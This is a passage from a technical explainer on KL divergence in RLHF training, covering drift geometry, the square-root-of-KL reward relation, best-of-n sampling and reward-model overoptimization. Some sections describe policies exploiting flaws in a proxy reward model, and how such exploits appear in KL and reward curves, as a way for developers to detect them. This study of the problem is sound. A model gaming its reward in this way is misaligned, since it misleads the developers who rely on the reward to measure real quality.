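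F has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write out, but δθ⊤Fδθ has a simple meaning. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) shows that F is the covariance of the score, so δθ⊤Fδθ is the variance, across responses, of the change in log-probability that δθ causes. KL is about half that variance, which agrees with the rule v = 2·KL used earlier to plan sample sizes.

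The formula also explains why d makes sense as a distance. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) uses F to define distances between sets of weights. Between two very close sets, that distance is the square root of twice the KL, or √2 times d.

### Steady movement, wandering and a penalty

Suppose each training step t adds an update uₜ to the weights, and F stays roughly constant. After T steps, δθ is the sum of the updates, and the KL is

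$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_s^\top F\, u_t.$$

The T terms with s = t are the KLs that each step would cause on its own. Each of the other T(T − 1) terms involves two different steps, and is positive when they push in the same direction and negative when they push in opposite directions.

If every step is identical, each of the T² terms equals κ, the KL of a single step. The total KL is then κT², so d is √κ·T and grows linearly with the number of steps. If the steps point in random directions, the terms that pair different steps average to zero. Only T terms are left, so KL is κT and d grows as the square root of the number of steps.

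These two kinds of growth produce very different totals. If a single step gives a KL of 0.00001 nats, 1,000 identical steps give 10 nats, but 1,000 random steps give only 0.01 nats. After 2,000 steps, the totals are 40 nats and 0.02 nats. A run with updates this small could hardly reach several nats through random steps alone.

Real updates combine a steady part with noise from the sampled responses. After T steps, their KL is roughly κ_d T² + κ_n T, where κ_d is the single-step KL of the steady part and κ_n is that of the noise. Even if the noise contributes 100 times as much KL as the steady part in one step, the two contributions are equal after 100 steps, and the steady part accounts for about 91% of the total after 1,000. Individual updates can therefore look almost random in a run where d soon grows almost linearly.

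A KL penalty adds a pull back toward the original model. Zhang and Ba show that for small changes the gradient of the KL is about Fδθ, so the pull grows in proportion to how far the policy has moved. At the start the pull is close to zero, and the policy moves as if there were no penalty. Later the pull balances the push from the reward, and both KL and d level off. If that push stays constant, the final d is proportional to 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient, so doubling β halves the final d and cuts the final KL to a quarter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a run with a higher penalty could also need more steps to reach a given KL.

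For some algorithms, quadratic growth provably can't last. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves that under its update rule, the KL from the supervised model after t iterations is at most r_max(t − 1)/λ, where r_max is the largest possible reward and λ is a regularization coefficient. The bound applies to the choice at each point in a response. Because the bound grows linearly with t, KL can follow a square law for a while but must eventually fall below it.

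A developer can tell these patterns apart by plotting the logarithm of KL against the logarithm of the step number. Steady movement gives a slope of 2, wandering gives 1, and a run that has leveled off gives 0. The earliest points are the least reliable.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a policy makes 200 independent choices per response, each between two tokens that start at even odds. Training shifts the logit of every choice (the log of the odds of one token against the other) by the same amount, s. For one choice, F is a single number, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds. The approximate KL is therefore s²/8 per choice, or 25s² for the response, so d should be 5s. The table compares d = 5s with exact values.

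| Logit shift | Probability of favored token | Exact KL (nats) | d | d predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 3.92 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 14.8 | 3.85 | 4.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.832 | 48.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 3.2 | 0.961 | 105.6 | 10.3 | 16.0 |

At 3.92 nats, the policy gives its own typical response about 50 times the probability that the original model gave it, yet the straight line is off by only 1%. The approximation works because it only needs the shift in each choice to be small, and 3.92 nats spread over 200 choices is about 0.02 nats each. A KL of several nats on a long response is therefore no reason to expect the straight line to fail.

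At a shift of 1.6, the exact d is 6.9, well below 8.0, because the favored token already has a probability of 0.83 and raising the logit further increases that probability less and less. Even if the policy always chose the favored token, the KL would be 200·log 2, or 138.6 nats, so d cannot exceed 11.8.

In real responses, most token choices don't start at even odds, and changing an early token changes which choices come later. But the example does show that d can bend downward with no penalty and no change in how fast the weights move.

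### What training runs show

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the clearest example of steady movement in RLHF itself. In its runs without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately quadratically with the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly linearly. With larger penalties, KL converged. Both results match the theory, although the paper doesn't fit an exponent to the curves.

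According to the paper, PPO's implicit penalty on each update makes the KL from the original model grow much more slowly. In a steady run, d should still rise in a straight line, but less steeply.

The slope of the line also differs between models. A policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it does show that two runs can't be assumed to have the same KL after the same number of steps.

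Stronger evidence that training keeps its direction comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training. R², the share of variance the line explains, was typically near 0.8. They also had the base model write a fixed set of responses, then tracked the log-probability that later checkpoints gave to each token. These log-probabilities moved about as linearly as the weights. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

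An R² of 0.8 should be compared with about 0.44, the average for a weight that follows a random walk when plotted against time. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave values around 0.4, so its weights fit a straight line no better than a random walk would. The reinforcement learning runs were clearly steadier. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even higher average R² of 0.914 for the largest single component of the weight change.

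Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise. A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to every token in a response, including mistaken ones. Averaging over many responses cancels most of these errors in credit and leaves the patterns common to successful answers. Their theorem covers GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of others sampled for the same prompt. While the policy is close to its starting point, the GRPO gradient stays near one fixed direction, the average score (gradient of log-probability) of successful responses under the original model. The gradient's size along that direction is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This factor grows from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, which is steady enough to give a roughly straight path.

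They also tested other explanations. The paths stayed linear when they replaced the AdamW optimizer with plain gradient descent, and when they skipped supervised fine-tuning. The paths also stayed linear at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times a typical value, even though training became less stable and accuracy on a mathematics test fell by roughly 30%. A straight path therefore doesn't show that a run is healthy. It is less certain that training with a learned reward model gives equally straight paths, since these experiments didn't use one.

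*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) reports results that are harder to reconcile with this account. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. Some runs used an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, while others used a maximum-entropy reward, which replaces the penalty with a bonus for responses that are unlikely under the current policy. That reward doesn't depend on the original model, so it doesn't keep the policy close to it. They tried more than 40 configurations, with one random seed each, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the summaries with reference summaries.

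In the well-tuned penalized runs, KL rose early and then slowed down, as expected. In the maximum-entropy runs, KL grew roughly linearly with steps for the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, so d grew only as the square root of steps. The model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KLs similar to those the other two reached without serious harm, although Çağatan and Akgün caution that single-seed runs can't fully rule out chance as the cause.

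The linear growth of KL could mean that the policies were wandering rather than moving in one direction. It could also come from the learning rate, which fell linearly over each run. If a policy moves in one direction while the learning rate falls steadily to zero, KL reaches 19% of its final value a quarter of the way through, 56% at halfway and 88% at three quarters. With a constant learning rate, KL would grow with the square of training time, reaching 6%, 25% and 56% at the same points. The first curve could easily look linear.

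Another measurement in the study counts against the learning-rate explanation. In the maximum-entropy runs, the KL between successive policies kept increasing, when a falling learning rate should have made it shrink. If these growing updates had all pointed in the same direction, the total KL would have risen faster than the square of the number of updates, but it rose more slowly. The updates were probably changing direction and partly canceling, but the study didn't measure direction, so this is a guess.

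Steady movement is a good default assumption for a run with no KL penalty and a constant learning rate, and the KL curve will often show when that assumption is wrong.

### What a bend in the curve can mean

The learning rate is the first thing to check when a plot of d against steps bends. With optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, the size of an update depends mostly on the learning rate. A falling rate flattens the curve even if nothing else slows the drift. Warm-up, which raises the rate from zero at the start of a run, bends the curve upward. During a linear warm-up, d grows with the square of the number of steps, so KL grows with the fourth power. After a linear warm-up of 100 steps, d follows a straight line that, extended back, reaches zero at step 50. Plotting d against the sum of the learning rates so far, instead of the step count, should straighten both kinds of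 bend.

If the curve still flattens after that correction, the policy may have settled most of the choices that the reward affects, as in the last rows of the table. The training signal may also be fading. For example, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt once all the sampled responses get the same score. A KL penalty also flattens the curve. If KL falls, the policy is moving back toward the original model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows a case where ordinary RLHF pushed KL too high and then reduced it as training converged.

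Changes in response length can also bend the curve. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), responses grew until many hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, then became shorter and settled at a steadier length. KL fluctuated after the responses hit the limit, then stabilized.

A sudden jump in KL usually means that training is unstable. By the quadratic formula, KL grows with the square of an update's length, so an update ten times the normal length has 100 times the KL. Xu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the KL of one plain gradient step. The limit grows with the square of the learning rate and with the average squared advantage (how much better a response scored than expected), so a few extreme scores can cause a large move. *GRPO-λ* (2025) kept KL quite stable over training and credits a floor of −0.1 on negative advantages with preventing an explosion.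 Limiting the size of updates may not be enough. In runs with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Çağatan and Akgün reduced PPO's clip range from 0.2 to 0.0001, which limits how much an update can profit from changing a token's probability. The KL between successive policies still kept growing, and the model still overoptimized.

A smooth upward bend is more worrying, since it can mean that the policy has found a new way to exploit the reward model. Suppose the exploit depends on a token that the original model chose one time in 1,000. Shifting its logit by 2 raises its probability to only 0.7%, and d for that one choice is 0.09. A shift of 4 gives a probability of 5% and a d of 0.39, and a shift of 8 gives 75% and a d of 2.15. Even though the logit moved at a constant rate, each doubling of the shift made d more than four times as large, because F is close to zero for a rare token and rises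 as the token becomes common. The exploit can therefore develop for a long time before it shows up in the KL. Reading some responses from before and after the bend is the best way to check for an exploit, and the bend is one possible reason to halt a run.

### When d adds up across stages

Developers often train in several stages. They may collect new human comparisons partway through, train a new reward model on them, and then continue from the current policy. If the first stage moves the policy a distance d₁ and the second moves it a further d₂, the quadratic formula gives the KL from the original model as

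$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2\,d_1 d_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two movements, with F used to measure lengths and angles. The distances add up to d₁ + d₂ only if the angle is zero. For two stages of 4 nats each, the total is 16 nats if the second continues in the same direction, 8 nats if it moves at a right angle, and zero if it undoes the first.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* assumes that d adds up in this way when it estimates the benefit of repeatedly retraining the reward model. It bases the assumption on how KL grew within single runs, and it lists checking for deviations as future work. The assumption is probably too strong, because a new reward model is meant to correct the old one's mistakes, which means moving in a different direction or partly back. The difference between stages that point in the same direction and stages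 that don't grows with the number of stages. Four stages with d = 2 each give a total d of 8, or 64 nats, if they all point in the same direction, but only 4, or 16 nats, if they are all at right angles.

A developer doesn't need the assumption, because they can measure the total KL from the original model directly at the end of each stage. If they also measure each stage's own KL, they can calculate the angle φ between the directions of the two stages. For example, if two stages of 4 nats each produce a total of 12 nats, then cos φ is (12 − 4 − 4)/(2·2·2) = 0.5, so the second stage moved the model at about 60 degrees to the first.

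The same calculation works on the two halves of a single run, using a checkpoint from the middle. The cosine is near 1 if the policy kept moving in the same direction and near 0 if the two halves moved in unrelated directions. This test still works when the learning rate changes during the run, unlike the shape of the KL curve, so it could help show whether the maximum-entropy runs were wandering. It becomes unreliable once the KL is large enough for the quadratic approximation to fail.

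## Why reward rises with the square root of KL

In many RLHF runs, the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL, regardless of how many steps the policy took to reach that d. The small-change reasoning that makes d a distance explains part of this. The rest is explained by a limit on how much reward any policy can gain at a given KL, whatever algorithm trained it.

### What Anthropic's runs showed

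Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used PPO to train policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They split their comparison data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained the policies against reward models from one half and also scored them with reward models from the other. The scores followed nearly straight lines for much of training when plotted against d. When the team used the same reward models to train and score every policy, the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel.

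The KL penalty probably had little to do with this. Its coefficient was 0.001, and KL typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty rarely took more than 0.1 points off the reward. When one response scores 0.1 points higher than another, there is a 52.5% chance that a person prefers it.

The lines were straightest for policies trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model. Smaller policies were less stable, probably because the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few responses like those of a small policy. The team cut some of the smaller policies' runs short. High scores became less trustworthy as training went on. After about 150,000 training samples in one run, the reward model used for training gave clearly higher scores than a second reward model trained on the other half of the data.

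### Reward changes at first order, KL at second

Bai and colleagues explain the straight lines with a series expansion. Suppose training moves the policy a small distance s in a fixed direction. KL has no first-order term, so it is about b·s² for some constant b. Reward does have one, so it rises by about a·s for some constant a. Since d, the square root of KL, is about √b·s, the gain in reward is about (a/√b)·d, which is linear in d.

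Reward has a first-order term because nobody had optimized the original model for this reward, so there is no reason for it to sit exactly at a peak. If it did, the first-order coefficient a would be zero, and moving away would lower the reward in proportion to s², and therefore to KL.

The slope of the line shows how efficiently a run uses its KL. To average the reward over the current policy's responses, one can average it over the original model's responses and weight each by π/π₀. The gain is therefore the covariance between the reward and π/π₀ across the original model's responses. For a small change, π/π₀ is about 1 + ℓ, where ℓ is the log-ratio, and the variance of ℓ is about 2·KL. This gives

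$$\text{gain} \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma\, d,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the original model's responses to a prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the reward and the log-ratio.

ρ is 1 if training raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward, and 0 if the changes in log-probability are unrelated to reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward. At a ρ of 0.5, such changes account for three quarters of the KL, and the policy needs four times as much KL for the same gain in reward as it would at a ρ of 1. Reward rises in a straight line with the square root of KL only while ρ stays the same.

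### Why tens of nats can still behave like a small change

Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in the range where the expansion works. This is surprising, because tens of nats don't look like a small change. At 25 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 70 billion times as likely under the policy as under the original model, so π/π₀ is far from 1 + ℓ.

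The change at each token can still be small, as in the earlier example of a policy that makes 200 independent choices between two tokens. A KL of 25 nats over a 400-token response averages only about 0.06 nats per token. If the reward also depends on many small choices, it can stay close to its straight line.

If the reward in the 200-choice example is one point per favored token, its standard deviation under the original model is 7.07 points, and the predicted gain with ρ = 1 is exactly 10·d.

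| Logit shift | KL (nats) | d | Actual gain (points) | Predicted gain, 10·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 1.98 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| 0.8 | 14.8 | 3.85 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 | 48.1 | 6.94 | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| 3.2 | 105.6 | 10.27 | 92.2 | 102.7 |

The gain is 4% below the line at 48 nats and 10% below at 106 nats. At the same logit shift, d is 36% below its own line. Reward stays closer to linear in d because both grow more slowly as the probabilities of the favored tokens approach 1.

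A real reward model scores the whole response, and its score may depend on combinations of words, so it needn't be a sum over tokens. The example shows that a nearly straight line is possible at 100 nats, but not that every run should produce one.

### The most reward for a given KL

A different argument doesn't depend on small changes at all. It asks which policy has the highest average reward among all those with the same KL from the original model. The answer is an exponentially tilted version of the original:

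$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\right].$$

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e^λ, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A larger λ shifts the distribution further toward high rewards.

To see why this policy is the best one, take any other policy π and work out its KL from π_λ. Since log π_λ equals log π₀ + λr − log Z,

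$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z(\lambda).$$

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when π is π_λ. So a policy with the same KL from the original model as π_λ can't have a higher average reward than π_λ. The tilted policy also maximizes reward minus β times KL, with λ = 1/β.

When the reward is Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, tilting simply moves the whole bell curve up. The mean rises by λσ² and the spread doesn't change. The KL is λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

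$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

which is the small-change formula with ρ = 1. For a Gaussian reward it is exact at any KL. For other rewards the expressions for the gain and the KL are approximations that hold when λ is small.

If σ is one point, 8 nats is enough for a gain of 4 points, and another 4 points would take 24 more nats. At 50 nats, the average reward would be 10 standard deviations above the original model's average. The original model would practically never write a response that good, so nobody can check by sampling whether its rewards are still Gaussian at that level.

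Some training results suggest that the simple picture holds in practice. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the right answer. Penalizing KL in either direction gave similar curves of reward against KL. The paper suggests that the two KLs were nearly equal because the policy hadn't moved far, but it labels this as speculation and notes that longer runs could differ. Equal KLs would support the formula but wouldn't prove that the change was small, since tilting a Gaussian reward distribution gives the same KL in both directions however far it is tilted.

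### The upper bound

The formula is also a ceiling. Because D_KL(π || π_λ) can't be negative, every policy π satisfies

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \log Z(\lambda)$$

for every positive λ. With a Gaussian reward, log Z is λμ + λ²σ²/2. Subtracting λμ from both sides and dividing by λ gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

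The policy π doesn't depend on λ, so we can choose the λ that minimizes the right side, which is λ = √(2·KL)/σ. Each of the two terms is then σ√(KL/2), so the gain is at most σ√(2·KL).

The proof still works if log Z is smaller than the Gaussian value. A reward is sub-Gaussian if its log Z is at most λμ + λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound for all such rewards. The bound applies to every policy, so no training algorithm can exceed it. Somewhat heavier tails raise the bound by a term proportional to KL, and with heavy enough tails there is no bound.

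*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a similar short proof for Gaussian rewards and adds a second limit that depends on how much preference data the developers collected. The paper traces the square-root dependence to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of selection bias, which arises when people choose what to report after looking at their data. Training against a reward is also a kind of selection, and the KL limits how selective it can be.

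The σ in this bound is the standard deviation of reward among responses to the same prompt, which is easy to confuse with the standard deviation across all prompts. Suppose typical responses score −3 on hard prompts and +3 on easy ones, but responses to the same prompt differ by only about a point. Then σ is about 1, not 3, because training can't change which prompts the policy receives.

For a lopsided reward, the σ in the bound can also be much larger than the ordinary standard deviation. Suppose one response in 1,000 earns a point and the rest earn nothing. The standard deviation is 0.032, but a policy that always earns the point gains about 32 times that much, at a KL of only 6.9 nats. The bound still holds because the smallest σ that makes this reward sub-Gaussian is 0.27, which allows a gain of about one point at that KL. A developer who instead uses the standard deviation of a few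 hundred sampled rewards may get a ceiling that is far too low.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises reward without training. It draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept responses have their own distribution, so best-of-n counts as a policy and has a KL from the original model.

To calculate that KL, give each response a rank u, the fraction of the original model's responses that score no higher. If no two responses tie and each one is individually rare, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and since the density under the original model is 1, this is also the ratio π/π₀. The KL is the average log of that ratio:

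$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u].$$

For the best of n, uⁿ is itself uniform, and the log of a uniform variable averages −1, so log u averages −1/n. The KL is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, although researchers had used it for years as if it were always exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always picks the better one, its KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit and gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

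The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 1,000 and no response more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers such as "yes" and "no" don't.

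For a Gaussian reward, the expected gain from best-of-n is the average maximum of n normal variables, which can be compared with the ceiling:

| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling, σ√(2·KL) | Expected gain | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ | 91% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ | 95% |

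Best-of-n comes within 10% of the ceiling at every n in the table, and its gain is almost proportional to d. It can't reach high KLs, though, because a KL of 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

### How close reinforcement learning comes to the limit

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest possible gain without assuming that the reward is Gaussian. For a tilted policy, the log-ratio is λr − log Z. Averaging it over the tilted policy's responses gives the KL in the usual direction, and averaging it over the original model's responses gives minus the KL in the other direction. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

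$$\lambda \cdot \text{gain} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

The √KL relation still holds when the reward is Gaussian, because both KLs then equal λ²σ²/2 and the gain is λσ², which equals σ√(2·KL). The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the exact formula disproves the relation. For rewards that aren't Gaussian, the formula gives the right curve, which may bend away from the line in either direction.

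The same researchers estimated this curve for summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and for giving safe answers to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they sampled 10,000 responses from the original model and reweighted them by reward. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL they tested. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported the best run of each.

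These comparisons cover only fairly low KLs. Reweighting 10,000 samples cannot produce an estimated KL above log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on a single sample. The comparisons therefore don't show how far a PPO run at 50 nats falls short of the best possible policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. A low ρ would explain this. Best-of-n selects responses only by reward, but training on noisy gradients also changes the policy in ways that don't increase the reward, and a change that helps on one prompt can shift responses to others. We can use KL to compare two runs of the same algorithm, but the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in best-of-n and PPO.

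### Where the straight line fits badly

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested the relation with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and mostly one policy size, 1.2 billion parameters. For both PPO and best-of-n, the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly with d. But the proxy curves bent at low KL, which the paper contrasts with the results of Bai and colleagues, and a few runs with very small reward models or little data didn't follow the pattern. A straight line fitted to part of a curve predicted the rest poorly, and the paper never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

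Changes in the correlation ρ could bend the curve early in two ways. Random noise in the updates adds KL without adding reward, and it matters most at the start. In the earlier example of noisy updates, the steady part's share of the KL rises from half after 100 steps to 91% after 1,000. If only the steady part earns reward, ρ rises from about 0.7 to 0.95, and the curve gets steeper. Easy early gains would have the opposite effect, because a policy that quickly learns to stop rambling, for example, might gain a lot of reward for little KL and then improve more slowly. The paper doesn't identify which of these happened, if either did.

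The paper's best-of-n curves were slightly concave, meaning that they flattened as d increased. A Gaussian reward would make them very slightly convex, since the share of the ceiling in the table rises with n. Very high proxy scores may have been rarer than a Gaussian would predict. The original model may also have sometimes given the same response more than once. The paper calculated the KL from the formula, which overstates it when responses repeat, and plotting the gains against too large a d would flatten the curve.

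The line is more useful for describing a run so far than for forecasting the rest of it. A slope fitted between 1 and 5 nats gives a rough idea of the reward at 8 nats, but it would be unwise to rely on it at 50 nats.

### What has become of the conjectures

Bai and colleagues offered several interpretations of the straight lines, which they labeled as conjectures. Later work has gone furthest with the idea that the line is an upper bound on reward at a given KL. Mroueh proved that a straight-line bound exists for sub-Gaussian rewards, but a PPO run follows a different line, with a slope of √2·ρσ instead of the bound's √2·σ. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n reached considerably higher reward than PPO at the same KL.

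They also proposed extending the relation by replacing d with a geodesic length, which is the length of the shortest path when the Fisher information matrix defines distance. In the example with 200 choices, this makes the fit worse. At the largest logit shift, the gain is 21% below a straight line in geodesic length, compared with 10% below the line in d. Geodesic length therefore doesn't always fit better than d, though one example can't establish which is better in general.

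A more practical suggestion was to use a small policy to predict a large one's reward. If the lines for different sizes are parallel, a developer could measure the slope on a small model, with less compute, and combine it with the large model's starting score. This requires ρσ to be the same for both models, which isn't guaranteed. A better model may write more consistent responses, which would give it a smaller σ and a shallower line. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which is some evidence against parallel lines, although the comparison used only two sizes.

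The most ambitious conjecture is about whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it show existing behaviors more often. Bai and colleagues admit that the question may be ill-defined, and suggest making it precise by counting a change as reuse of existing behaviors for as long as reward stays linear in d. Best-of-n supports this suggestion, because it can only select responses that the original model already writes, and its reward rises nearly linearly with d. Bai and colleagues noticed similar scaling in the selection experiments of Stiennon and colleagues.

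The reverse doesn't follow. The first-order argument assumes only that reward and KL change smoothly, so it would apply equally well to a new skill that the policy acquires through many small changes. At 25 nats, "existing behavior" also means little if finding one example of it takes 200 billion samples. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) studies a related question by comparing training on a task reward with distribution sharpening, which concentrates probability on responses the model already favors. To test the conjecture itself, researchers would have to check whether abilities missing from a large number of the original model's samples appear only after the reward curve leaves the line.

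Bai and colleagues also hoped that departures from the line might reveal unexpected behavior during training. The lopsided reward shows how. Suppose that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and earns a point, and that training gradually makes such responses more common. At first, the policy gains 0.045 points per unit of d. By the time half the responses use the exploit, the average gain has reached 0.30 points per unit of d, so the curve bends sharply upward. Reading some responses is the way to check for this, as with an upward bend in d.

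The same bend would appear if the rare responses were really better, such as correct solutions to a hard problem, so the bend alone doesn't show that something is wrong. Even when the line stays straight, the true reward can start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, because the line depends only on the score that training optimizes.

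## Where true quality peaks as KL grows

As d (the square root of KL) increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward usually peaks and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, gives the most detailed measurements of this peak, made with GPT-3 models. Later studies found similar peaks in newer models, but the true reward at a given KL can also depend on the training method.

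### The gold-model experiment

Finding the peak with human labelers would require new judgments at many different KLs for every reward model tested. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the rest for validation. They excluded two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing.

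They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO with no KL penalty or best-of-n sampling. Throughout, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL from the original model. They shifted the scores so that the original model averages zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gold scores are a "true reward"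 only by definition, and the experiment can't detect where they differ from what people want.

### The fitted curves

For best-of-n, the gold reward R closely follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted and depend on the proxy and the method. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is usually also written as β.

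Since d² is the KL, the best-of-n curve is α√KL − β·KL. The first term is linear in d, and the second is a loss proportional to KL. In the RL curve, the loss is βd·log d, which grows more slowly than the best-of-n loss at high KL. Dividing each curve by d gives the average gain per unit of d, which falls by β with each extra unit of d for best-of-n and by about 0.69β each time d doubles for RL.

For best-of-n, α is the initial slope of the curve. For RL, α is the gold reward at a KL of 1 nat, because log 1 is zero.

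The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They also tested whether an RL curve fitted at low KL predicts the gold reward at higher KL. This test is weaker because they had already used all the RL results to choose the formula.

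The RL formula can't be right near the origin. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which becomes infinite as d approaches zero, but the reward's initial slope should be finite. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the formula exceeds the Gaussian ceiling of √2·d whenever KL is below about 0.13 nats. The paper acknowledges the infinite slope. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. A power law also has a finite slope at the origin, but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits made it nearly identical to the logarithmic curve. The formula summarizes the data well at moderate and high KL, but nobody has derived it from a theory of how reward models fail.

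### Where the peak is

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d where the maximum occurs.

For RL, setting the slope to zero gives log d = α/β − 1. Putting this back into the formula leaves a gold reward of d·β, so

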